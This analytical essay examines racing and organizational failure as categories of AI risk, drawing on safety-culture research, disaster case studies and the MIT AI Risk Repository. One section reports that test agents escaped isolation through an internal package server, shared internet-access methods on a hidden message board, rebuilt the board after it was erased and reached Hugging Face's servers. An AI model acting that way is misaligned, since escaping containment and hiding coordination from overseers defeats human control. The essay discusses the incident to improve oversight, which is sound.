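"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends the "Swiss cheese model" of safety, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. For an AI developer, the layers might include information security, software that detects unusual behaviour, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose that three layers each miss one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, together they miss only one in a thousand.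 But if a manager exempts a project from all three, none of them can catch a dangerous event in that project. This is a good reason to examine how a company makes decisions as well as which safeguards it has.

Hendrycks and colleagues also accuse some organizations of "safetywashing", or exaggerating their commitment to safety. A company might advertise its dedication to safety while employing very few people to work on it. It might also present a capability advance as a safety advance, for example by claiming that a model with better reasoning follows human values more closely. Honest researchers can make the same mistake, because safety and capability are hard to separate. Training a model to satisfy its users makes it less likely to produce toxic language, but also makes it better at planning and writing code, and so more dangerous if misused.

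The proposed solution is to measure both safety and general capabilities, and to count a method as reducing overall risk only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities. This standard is demanding and probably harder to apply than it sounds, because somebody has to choose the measures, and a company that chooses its own could still pick ones that make its methods look better than they are.

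The other remedies are mostly borrowed from industries such as finance, medicine and nuclear power:

- Outside red teams look for hazards before release, and the company releases a model in stages so that it can fix problems while few people are using it.
- The company presents positive evidence that its plans are safe before training begins, so that critics don't have to prove danger.
- A chief risk officer reviews major decisions, and an internal audit team reports directly to the board.
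- The company prepares plans for security and safety incidents.
- At least 30% of its research scientists work on safety.

A company can adopt all of these measures without its rivals' agreement, which is a practical reason to list organizational failure separately from racing. Critch and Russell's taxonomy and *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead divide the same conduct among several entries.

A fictional story in the paper shows how the category overlaps with others. A company hires a chief risk officer only because regulators require one. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but the other executives disagree, and one points out that competitors do much less. The officer eventually resigns and, because of a non-disparagement agreement, says nothing in public. Terrorists then use a later model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The harm comes from malicious use, and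 the executives used competition as one of their excuses, but the company also passed up several chances to prevent it.

### Two theories of accidents

The category draws on two bodies of research that disagree about how much good management can achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.

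Research on *high-reliability organizations* began from the observation that some nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems rarely have catastrophes despite being complex and dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the staff of these organizations as preoccupied with failure. Staff report every mistake, study near misses as carefully as accidents, and practise responding to surprises.

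If Perrow is right, even a conscientious AI developer should expect a serious accident eventually. Better staff training would help less than changing the system, for example by isolating its parts or not building the most dangerous version. If the research on high-reliability organizations is the better guide, developers with similar technology should have very different safety records, and those that investigate near misses should do best.

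AI development seems to fit Perrow's description of complexity, since nobody fully understands how large neural networks work. Coupling varies more between AI systems. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one leaves people time to react, while thousands of AI agents working on shared computers may not. AI developers also lack the long experience with a slowly changing technology that high-reliability organizations have. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these organizations' habits but warn that the habits are not a cure-all.

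The two theories are hard to test against each other because catastrophes are rare, so a developer that has never had one may be reliable or may have been lucky.

### How organizations get used to danger

Good habits can also decay without anyone deciding to abandon them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster and developed the idea of the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a practice that violates safety norms because they repeat it and nothing terrible happens. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies.

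In the Challenger case, engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals (O-rings) in the shuttle's booster rockets. They documented the damage openly, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. NASA launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. This explanation differs from one in which managers weighed lives against the schedule, because the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

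Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to improvising fixes for minor faults, often without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, they misread the reactor's condition. Boeing made the 737 MAX's new flight-control software more powerful during development but let it depend on a single sensor, and assessed each change as acceptable. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms from the three cases and believe all four are already operating in AI development.

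| Mechanism | Historical example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Production pressure*: schedules make safety work look like an obstacle | Engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch | Staff who urge caution have to overcome those who want speed |
| *False assurance from prior success*: people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals | Good test scores and uneventful releases make stricter standards harder to argue for |
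| *Structural secrecy*: divisions and hierarchies keep information from people who could act on it | Warnings at Three Mile Island never reached those with the authority and knowledge to respond | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect release decisions |
| *Erosion of independent oversight*: regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

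Barkett and colleagues claim that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. For example, a review board can hold every review but approve slightly more damage each time. If they are right, adding more procedures will not be enough. They recommend that safety teams report to managers who are not responsible for release dates and who cannot be overruled by those responsible for releases. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing, and to move a release to the next stage only when there is positive evidence that it is safe.

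### How much does the analogy support?

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters show how drift can lead to catastrophe but not how often it does. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators write such reports after disasters. The paper also cites a 2023 review of 33 studies by Sedlar and colleagues, which found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. The review makes drift at AI companies more plausible, but if drift is present wherever people look for it, including in industries where most organizations never have a disaster, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

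The claim about full compliance fits Challenger best. At Three Mile Island, by Barkett and colleagues' own account, daily practice had moved far from the formal procedures. They also write that people in all three cases raised concerns through appropriate channels and were overruled, which is hard to reconcile with their description of operators who handled problems informally and did not report them.

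There is even less evidence from AI companies. The works cited for the claim that those who urge caution now bear the burden of proof include Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race and a book from 2014. Neither is based on observing how a laboratory decides to release a model. In at least one recent case, a company did choose caution. OpenAI announced a pause in training in August 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported was its first over safety concerns.

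Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and acknowledge that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of safety policies could also occur in organizations that are learning. AI companies are also more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, although awareness may not help if the incentives stay the same.

They propose telling learning from drift by collecting successive versions of companies' safety policies and comparing the changes with events. Policies should become stricter or more precise after new safety findings if a company is learning, and more permissive after competitive events if it is drifting. The revisions so far show signs of both. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause both loosened commitments because of what competitors might do. OpenAI's stricter monitoring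 after the Hugging Face breach looks more like learning, though the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident.

In a larger study, it would be hard to tell from dates alone why a company revised a document, because rivals launch models and researchers report new dangers so often that almost any revision will closely follow both. Anyone coding the documents would also need the companies' stated reasons or internal records.

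### Departures from OpenAI

The best-known complaint about safety culture at an AI company came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. Ilya Sutskever, who led the "superalignment" team with him, had announced his departure a few days earlier, but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

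In August that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the company still had only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. He also said that there was a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AI risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

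OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It had set up a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the departing staff's concerns about advanced AI were overblown.

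Leike's statement carries weight because he ran the team and could see how the company treated it. The headcount is weaker evidence because it comes from one critic, who could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, and because people content with a company's priorities have less reason to talk to reporters about them. The departures show a serious disagreement over priorities at OpenAI, but not that the company released a dangerous model because of it.

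### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 is better evidence of organizational failure, because OpenAI investigated it and published the details. The models in its cybersecurity tests worked as *agents*, which could take many steps on their own. They escaped through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left files on this server to share ways of reaching the internet.

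OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several missed opportunities to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to agents using the message board, but decided that the test could continue.
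- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, the security team opened an incident. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board. Their team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed.
- By 8 July, the agents had built a new board. Three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

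This comes close to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy, since people inside the company had the information and the leaders handling the July incident did not. It also goes against the main habit of high-reliability organizations, because OpenAI had at least two near misses and investigated neither thoroughly enough. Perrow's theory explains other parts of what happened. The package server was an ordinary convenience, and the agents got through it by combining several previously unknown flaws. Better reporting might have stopped the tests in June, but it would not have revealed every flaw.

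OpenAI also had fewer layers of defence than usual, so it relied almost entirely on the isolated test environment. Besides the gap in its monitoring, it had not applied the safeguards used in its public products to these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

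OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe at NASA, because the run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

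It is less clear whether OpenAI had followed its existing rules. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to AI safety experts, the models might already have crossed a threshold at which the company's policy required a pause. If so, the breach would be an example of a company not applying its safety process, rather than completing it and drifting anyway.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the company accidentally gave them internet access during testing. The models did not have to break out of an isolated environment. Anthropic initially reported three cases and later a fourth. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence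 that the models were pursuing goals of their own. This makes the incidents look more like organizational failures, because people had set up the connection that the models used.

### Rules for how a developer runs itself

Governments have begun to regulate, or at least discuss, how AI developers are managed. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the Code's examples of such a culture: leaders set the tone, incentives and independence for staff discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments, employees have internal channels for reporting problems, and the company responds to what they report.

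These examples closely resemble Hendrycks and colleagues' description of safety culture, but the Code uses culture to control other risks. Poor culture is not one of the four systemic risks that developers must always assess. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies can also comply with the AI Act without following the Code.

California's SB 53 is a binding law, announced by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework that covers internal governance. About every three months they must also send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).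 According to Fisher Phillips, developers must give staff an anonymous way to report concerns and must not retaliate against employees responsible for managing AI risks who report them. Brookings calls this side of the law "cultural governance".

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm. That change spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it leaves out some near misses, which high-reliability organizations consider the best source of lessons. The sightings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 were near misses of this kind.

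SB 53 also lets each developer decide much of what it promises in its framework. A company can satisfy that part of the law by promising little and keeping its promises. The law is therefore better at catching companies that break their own rules than companies that gradually loosen them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general, goes further on outside checks but has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

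1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The design resembles the Swiss cheese model, and the internal team and board committee are close to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023. It also addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had in July. The controls should keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways, and the board would hear from more than one source. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

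In December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

How much the auditors add will depend on their independence. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who are not funded by the companies they assess and who can publish what they find, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

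## What happens to racing and organizational failure when dozens of taxonomies are merged?

When Slattery and colleagues merged 74 documents into the MIT AI Risk Repository, they made racing one of 24 subdomains, called "competitive dynamics", and grouped it with job losses and environmental damage. Organizational failure did not get its own heading. Entries about how developers manage themselves ended up under several headings, and the coders left out at least one.

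### How the team built the Repository

The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024 for documents that combined terms for AI, for risk, and for a framework, taxonomy or review. The search and additions from citations and experts produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that used their decisions to put the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once several conditions, including a run of 50 irrelevant records, suggested that few relevant ones remained, which left 9,343 records unscreened. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43.

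Experts and members of the public have since suggested another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025.

Two of the team's rules for selecting documents, both added after it registered its plan for the review, probably affected how much it found about racing. The first excludes documents about a single category of risk, which rules out work such as Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. The second excludes documents that discuss sources of risk very abstractly or explain how to assess risks. Critch and Krueger's taxonomy, the OECD's list and Google DeepMind's four areas are also missing from the 74 documents, although the paper does not give a reason for each omission.

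Five authors then copied out the risk categories and subcategories in each document, keeping the original wording, which gave 1,725 entries. Each entry is a category or subcategory from one document, not necessarily a distinct danger, so a document that divides privacy into six kinds contributes six entries.

Finally, coders assigned the entries to the two taxonomies. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. The coders went by the original wording and tried not to guess at what the authors meant. They could place 1,480 entries in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 in the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

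The team adapted both taxonomies from existing ones. It tried to code a sample of entries, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The Causal Taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of eight ways AI could become dangerous. An early version had an "environmental" option for risks that arise from circumstances rather than from an intentional actor. Racing might have fitted there, since Hendrycks and colleagues call its cause "environmental/structural". But to keep the taxonomy simple, the team reduced each of its three questions (who caused the risk, whether on purpose, and when) to two main answers and "other", which then included circumstances.

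### Starting from a DeepMind taxonomy

The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, led by Laura Weidinger of DeepMind. Slattery and colleagues chose it because it was among the most comprehensive they had found, and because it and its related papers were among the most cited. It had six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
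- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with AI
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

None of the initial taxonomy's 20 subcategories covered competition between developers or how a developer manages itself. When one of the coders applied the taxonomy to 100 entries, those that didn't fit were most often about failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or other failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain for the safety and limitations of AI systems. It put "governance failure" and "race dynamics and competitive pressure" (later renamed "competitive dynamics") in the existing sixth domain, with the environmental and socioeconomic harms.

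A taxonomy led by a developer's employee thus had no category for racing until entries from other taxonomies required one. This is weak evidence that Weidinger's team was reluctant to include racing, because the team had set out to list only harms from language models. The starting point still matters, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that beginning with an existing framework creates a particular "lens". If they had begun with Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories, organizational risks would have had a heading from the start, and the coders would have needed a reason to remove it.

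Among the 20 most cited documents, seven have a first author at a company that builds AI models (DeepMind, Google, ByteDance or Hugging Face). None of the seven has an entry coded under competitive dynamics, while three of the other 13 do. This difference could easily be a coincidence. If the three documents were chosen at random from the 20, there would be about a one in four chance that none came from a company. Three of the seven are also successive versions of Weidinger's taxonomy, so their omissions of racing are hardly independent.

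### What "competitive dynamics" covers

Subdomain 6.4 describes developers or "state-like actors" competing in an AI "race" by "rapidly developing, deploying ...". This increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

A longer description in the paper's supplement relies on five documents. It cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the idea that intense competition leads developers to put short-term goals, such as profit, ahead of society's long-term well-being. The claim that companies may cut corners on safety comes from McLean and colleagues' 2023 review of the literature on artificial general intelligence. The description cites a 2022 article by Steimers and Schneider for the point that the risks of immature systems are hard to identify and evaluate. For military races, it cites Hendrycks and colleagues again, along with a 2022 governance framework by Wirtz and colleagues.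 States in an arms race might take unwise risks, such as letting AI conduct cyberattacks or control swarms of drones on its own.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy, the fifth document, fits less well. The supplement compares AI developers to the fossil fuel industry and warns that developers focused on profit may allow widespread harms such as pollution and misinformation. That list of harms comes from Critch and Russell's definition of willful indifference, which does not require a rival, so the merger has put a developer's own misconduct under the heading for racing.

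The subdomain adds no direct evidence that racing makes AI less safe, because none of the five documents is a study of how AI companies decide when to release a model. It is better evidence of how widely people worry about racing, though the answer depends on what one counts.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
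| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% |
| Governance failure | 4% | 27% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | **1%** | **21%** |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | Under 1% | 3% |

Nineteen subdomains appear in more documents than competitive dynamics does, and four appear in fewer. The supplement's breakdown by cause implies 20 or 21 racing entries, while PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy with 1,686 of the Repository's records, lists 18. The share of documents that include competitive dynamics may be slightly too high, because the supplement's document-by-document table marks only 14 of the 74, or 19%.

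The largest group among the 18 entries comes from Uuk and colleagues' list of *sources* of systemic risk. The Repository counts these sources as risks, so anyone who cites it to show that experts consider racing a risk in its own right is relying partly on a list that classifies racing as a cause.

The entries also cover more than unsafe releases. One, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, concerns countries racing to develop AI ahead of their rivals. It emphasizes the instability the race could cause between states rather than harm from using the technology.

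The coders attributed 65% of the racing entries to humans and 10% to AI systems, and put the rest under "other". They coded 40% as intentional and 45% as unintentional. The split is understandable because a company may hurry on purpose without wanting the accident that follows. On timing, 55% of the entries did not clearly belong to the period before or after deployment.

### Where organizational failure went

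The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the current wording of all 24 subdomains, none of which is devoted to a developer's safety culture, internal checks or incentives. The definition of "Governance failure" concerns regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI. The supplement's longer description discusses unclear legal liability, slow lawmaking, and regulators who know less than the companies they regulate, which are mainly problems for public authorities.

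PromptRiskDB's *Organizational Factors can Reduce the Chances of Catastrophe* reproduces a Repository entry taken from Hendrycks and colleagues' section on organizational risks. The entry describes how high-reliability organizations avoid catastrophes by attending to human and organizational factors. The coders marked it "Excluded" and assigned it no cause. This is defensible, because the passage describes a way to prevent accidents and the Repository collects risks. But the passage also implies that neglecting these factors makes accidents more likely, and the coders' rule against interpretation kept them from recording that.

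PromptRiskDB also lists one entry from Hendrycks and colleagues' paper under governance failure. The entry is probably the paper's organizational category or part of it, because the other entries fall under headings that match malicious use, racing and rogue AIs. If so, a category about what happens inside a laboratory now falls under a definition that mostly covers events outside the laboratory.

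Critch and Russell's example of a lab leak is in the seventh domain, under "lack of capability or robustness", where the supplement lists it alongside undetected bugs and design errors. That heading describes a fault in the product, but a leaked model may work exactly as its developer intended, in which case the fault lies in the laboratory's security. The same domain contains an entry, also reproduced in PromptRiskDB, on the risk that AI may be prone to the "normal accidents" that Perrow described.

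Governance failure includes some problems that a developer could cause. Among its 56 entries in the unofficial copy, the most common source category is "Model Evaluations", so governance failure evidently covers weak testing as well as weak laws. Three documents account for more than half of those entries. To find out how many authors warn about badly managed laboratories, a researcher would have to read each entry, including those the coders excluded.

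The Domain Taxonomy has a subdomain for competitive dynamics, even though competitive dynamics is a cause of risk, not an effect. Sorting risks by their effects therefore doesn't justify leaving out a heading for poor safety culture, which is also a cause. The Causal Taxonomy doesn't fill this gap. It might classify a neglected safety procedure as human, unintentional and before deployment, but it would classify a typing error in the training data the same way.

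The omission matters in practice if developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues suggest. A company doing so would have to consider whether competition was leading it to release unsafe systems, but not whether its staff could report a problem without retaliation.

An earlier version of the taxonomy had 23 subdomains and did not include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. These risks now have their own subdomain, although only five documents mention them. One of the five, a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond, has no entries in any other subdomain. A similarly detailed document on safety culture might have led to a subdomain for organizational failure as well.

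### What the counts leave out

Slattery and colleagues say their domains overlap, but the coders placed each entry in only the most relevant subdomain. If an author warned that rushed releases would help criminals commit fraud, a coder would have to choose between competition and fraud. Racing is probably easy to undercount this way, because it does harm mainly through other risks. The 21% is therefore better understood as the share of documents with an entry mainly about competition, and more documents may mention it.

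Repetition, by contrast, can inflate the counts. The 74 documents include the three versions of Weidinger's taxonomy and two documents each by teams led by Hendrycks, Wirtz and Yoshua Bengio. Later authors also borrow from earlier ones, as Uuk and colleagues did from Hendrycks and colleagues. Ten documents that mention a danger may therefore represent far fewer than ten independent judgements.

The Repository does not record likelihood or severity, so the number of mentions does not measure how serious a risk is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts placed competitive dynamics among the three most severe risks, although it rarely appears in the database.

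The coding may also contain errors. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code each entry would have reduced mistakes and bias, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks in the same way. Because there are only about 20 racing entries, a few different coding decisions would noticeably change their total, but would make little difference to a large subdomain such as lack of robustness.

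### Mapping laws and policies

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used the Domain Taxonomy to see which risks governments address. It had a language model rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by a research group at Georgetown University. The subdomains covered by the most documents were:

1. security vulnerabilities and attacks
2. governance failure
3. lack of capability or robustness
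4. privacy
5. lack of transparency.

The five subdomains with the least coverage were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the devaluation of human work and culture. Competitive dynamics was in neither group.

Governance failure is far more prominent in these documents than in the risk taxonomies, but this does not show that governments are especially worried about how laboratories manage themselves. A law that creates an oversight body could count as covering governance failure simply because it provides oversight. The Initiative also found that the language model tended to overestimate coverage in documents that contained governance language. The collection consists mostly of US government documents, many of them only proposals, so it is a poor guide to policy elsewhere.

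A law can also reduce racing between developers without mentioning it, for example by requiring every developer to complete the same tests. Someone classifying the law by subject might put it under security or robustness and miss its effect on competition.

### Can an incident report capture racing?

The AI Incident Database collects public and expert reports of harm involving AI. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort these reports by the MIT taxonomies. The model summarizes each incident, assigns it a domain, a subdomain and a cause, and briefly explains each decision. In a separate step, it rates the severity of the harm. Mylius added ten categories of harm for these ratings, such as physical injury and financial loss, because the Domain Taxonomy classifies types of risk and has no specific headings for some kinds of harm.

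The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents classified under the older version of the taxonomy, which has 23 subdomains. Malicious use accounts for 283 and failures of AI systems for 261. Two of the seven domains, that of human-computer interaction and that of socioeconomic and environmental harm, together account for only 40. Competitive dynamics is one of six subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found no more than three incidents in that entire domain in any year from 2015 to 2025.

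The tool placed 958 of the 988 incidents after deployment and 22, or about 2%, before it. The Repository places 13% of its risks before deployment.

These figures are not good evidence that racing is harmless. People usually report an incident because somebody has been hurt, deceived or treated unfairly, and the classification describes that harm. A hurried release decision may have come months earlier, and the people reporting the harm may not know about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality, so the sample is biased. It says the current version of the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but even a perfect classifier could not identify a cause that was missing from the reports.

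A classifier would probably put the death of Adam Raine, for example, under unsafe reliance on AI or exposure to harmful content, and would record that it happened after deployment. Even if news reports mentioned his parents' allegation of a rushed launch, the classification would have no place for it, because each incident gets one subdomain and the harm to the boy would be the more obvious choice.

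Organizational failure is somewhat easier to capture, at least when it leads to a visible accident. A report on the Hugging Face breach could include the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed. But the report would probably still fall under security failure or model behaviour, since the taxonomy has no category for a company that fails to act on warnings.

A field for contributing causes would let coders record a cyberattack as the harm and a shortened test as one of its causes, without having to choose between them. For most incidents, however, the evidence would not be public, so the field would stay empty even if the developer had rushed.

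Even if incident databases recorded every cause, they could not show how much racing adds to the danger, because they leave out the hurried projects that turned out well. The histories of the 737 MAX and the Pinto leave out such projects too.

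## Is racing a risk in its own right or a cause of other risks?

Suppose two AI companies hurry to beat each other and both release poorly tested models. This harms people only if a criminal misuses one of the models, a model knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, or a model makes a serious mistake. A taxonomy with headings for misuse, misalignment and mistakes therefore seems to cover every harm this race could cause, and a heading for racing would list the same harms again.

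People who want a racing category can accept all of this. They reply that one race can contribute to all three kinds of harm, and that classifying each harm by its immediate cause hides what the harms have in common.

### Counting the same harm twice

Sienicki and Sienicki support the view that racing is a cause of other risks in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, which traces how AI could lead to extinction or another permanent catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail. They write that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms "rather than as a separate initiating event". It can affect how thoroughly a company evaluates a model, who gets access to it, how wide the safety margins are and when the company releases it. They add that anyone who claims such an effect has to establish it in the particular setting.

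In the shortened evaluation described earlier, the rival's launch mattered because it led managers to cut testing from eight weeks to one. To estimate how dangerous the model is, an auditor needs to know what one week of testing would miss. The reason for the cut doesn't affect that estimate, since the model would be just as dangerous if the managers had wanted to save money.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not hold this position consistently. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they list "competitive deployment" and organizational failure alongside misalignment and human misuse as distinct ways for a catastrophe to begin. They warn that their categories overlap, however, and the word "often" allows both statements to be true.

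Overlapping categories can lead people to count the same risk twice when they add them up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses from different sources can be summed even if the sources affect one another, as long as no loss appears twice. For example, a regulator might put the chance of an AI disaster over the next decade at 6% through misuse, 5% through misalignment and 1% through mistakes, for a total of 12%, assuming that at most one disaster will happen. That total already includes disasters that would happen because developers hurried. If those make up a third of it, adding a separate 4% for racing would raise the total to 16% without any change in the actual danger.

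This is a good reason not to give racing its own probability alongside misuse. It is a weaker reason to leave racing off a list without probabilities, and most of the taxonomies don't include any. The argument also fits companies better than states, because arms races between states can lead directly to war.

### Where does an accident begin?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long objected to explaining accidents by the events just before them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argues that the choice of an "initiating event" is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier one. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they reach someone suitable. If Leveson is right, the fact that racing is not an initiating event is no reason to reject it as a risk category, since which event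 counts as initiating depends on where the investigator stopped.

Leveson's example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Air traffic control had cleared the pilots to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. One pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, but that was the code for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of this mistake. They include the crew skipping a check because they were in a hurry, the charts and the computer using different codes for the same beacon, the airline not having warned its pilots about duplicate codes, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each is enough to explain the sequence of events, but each suggests a different repair, and retraining the crew would not have changed the charts.

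The Bhopal gas leak gives another reason to look at the earlier causes of an accident. Before the disaster, the plant's owners had cut the workforce, postponed maintenance and done away with the refrigeration, until almost any slip could cause a major accident. The leak happened after a worker failed to insert a disk while washing out some pipes. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted it, something else would have set off an accident, and notes that a similar leak had happened the year before. Similarly, a developer that bans the user who carried out the cyberattack still has a model that was tested for one week, and the next attacker may find the same weakness.

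The reason a developer shortens a model's test doesn't affect how dangerous that model is, but it does help predict what happens next. If managers shortened it because of a temporary staff shortage, the problem may not recur. If they shortened it because a rival launched, they will probably face the same choice at the next launch, and so will other companies.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) sorts the causes of accidents into three levels:

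1. The *what*: the events that directly produce the loss, such as an explosion.
2. The *who* and *how*: the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who misses an alarm.
3. The *why*: the missing or inadequate controls that allowed those conditions, including complacency, poor reporting and production pressure.

Causes at the first level are usually unique to one accident, while those at the third can contribute to many accidents throughout an organization or industry. Leveson therefore expects work on the third level to improve safety most. In Leveson's account, safety depends on keeping a system within certain limits. Leveson calls the people and machines that do this "controllers". They include operators, managers, government inspectors and automatic valves. Each controller acts on its own model of the system, and accidents can happen when that model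 is wrong.

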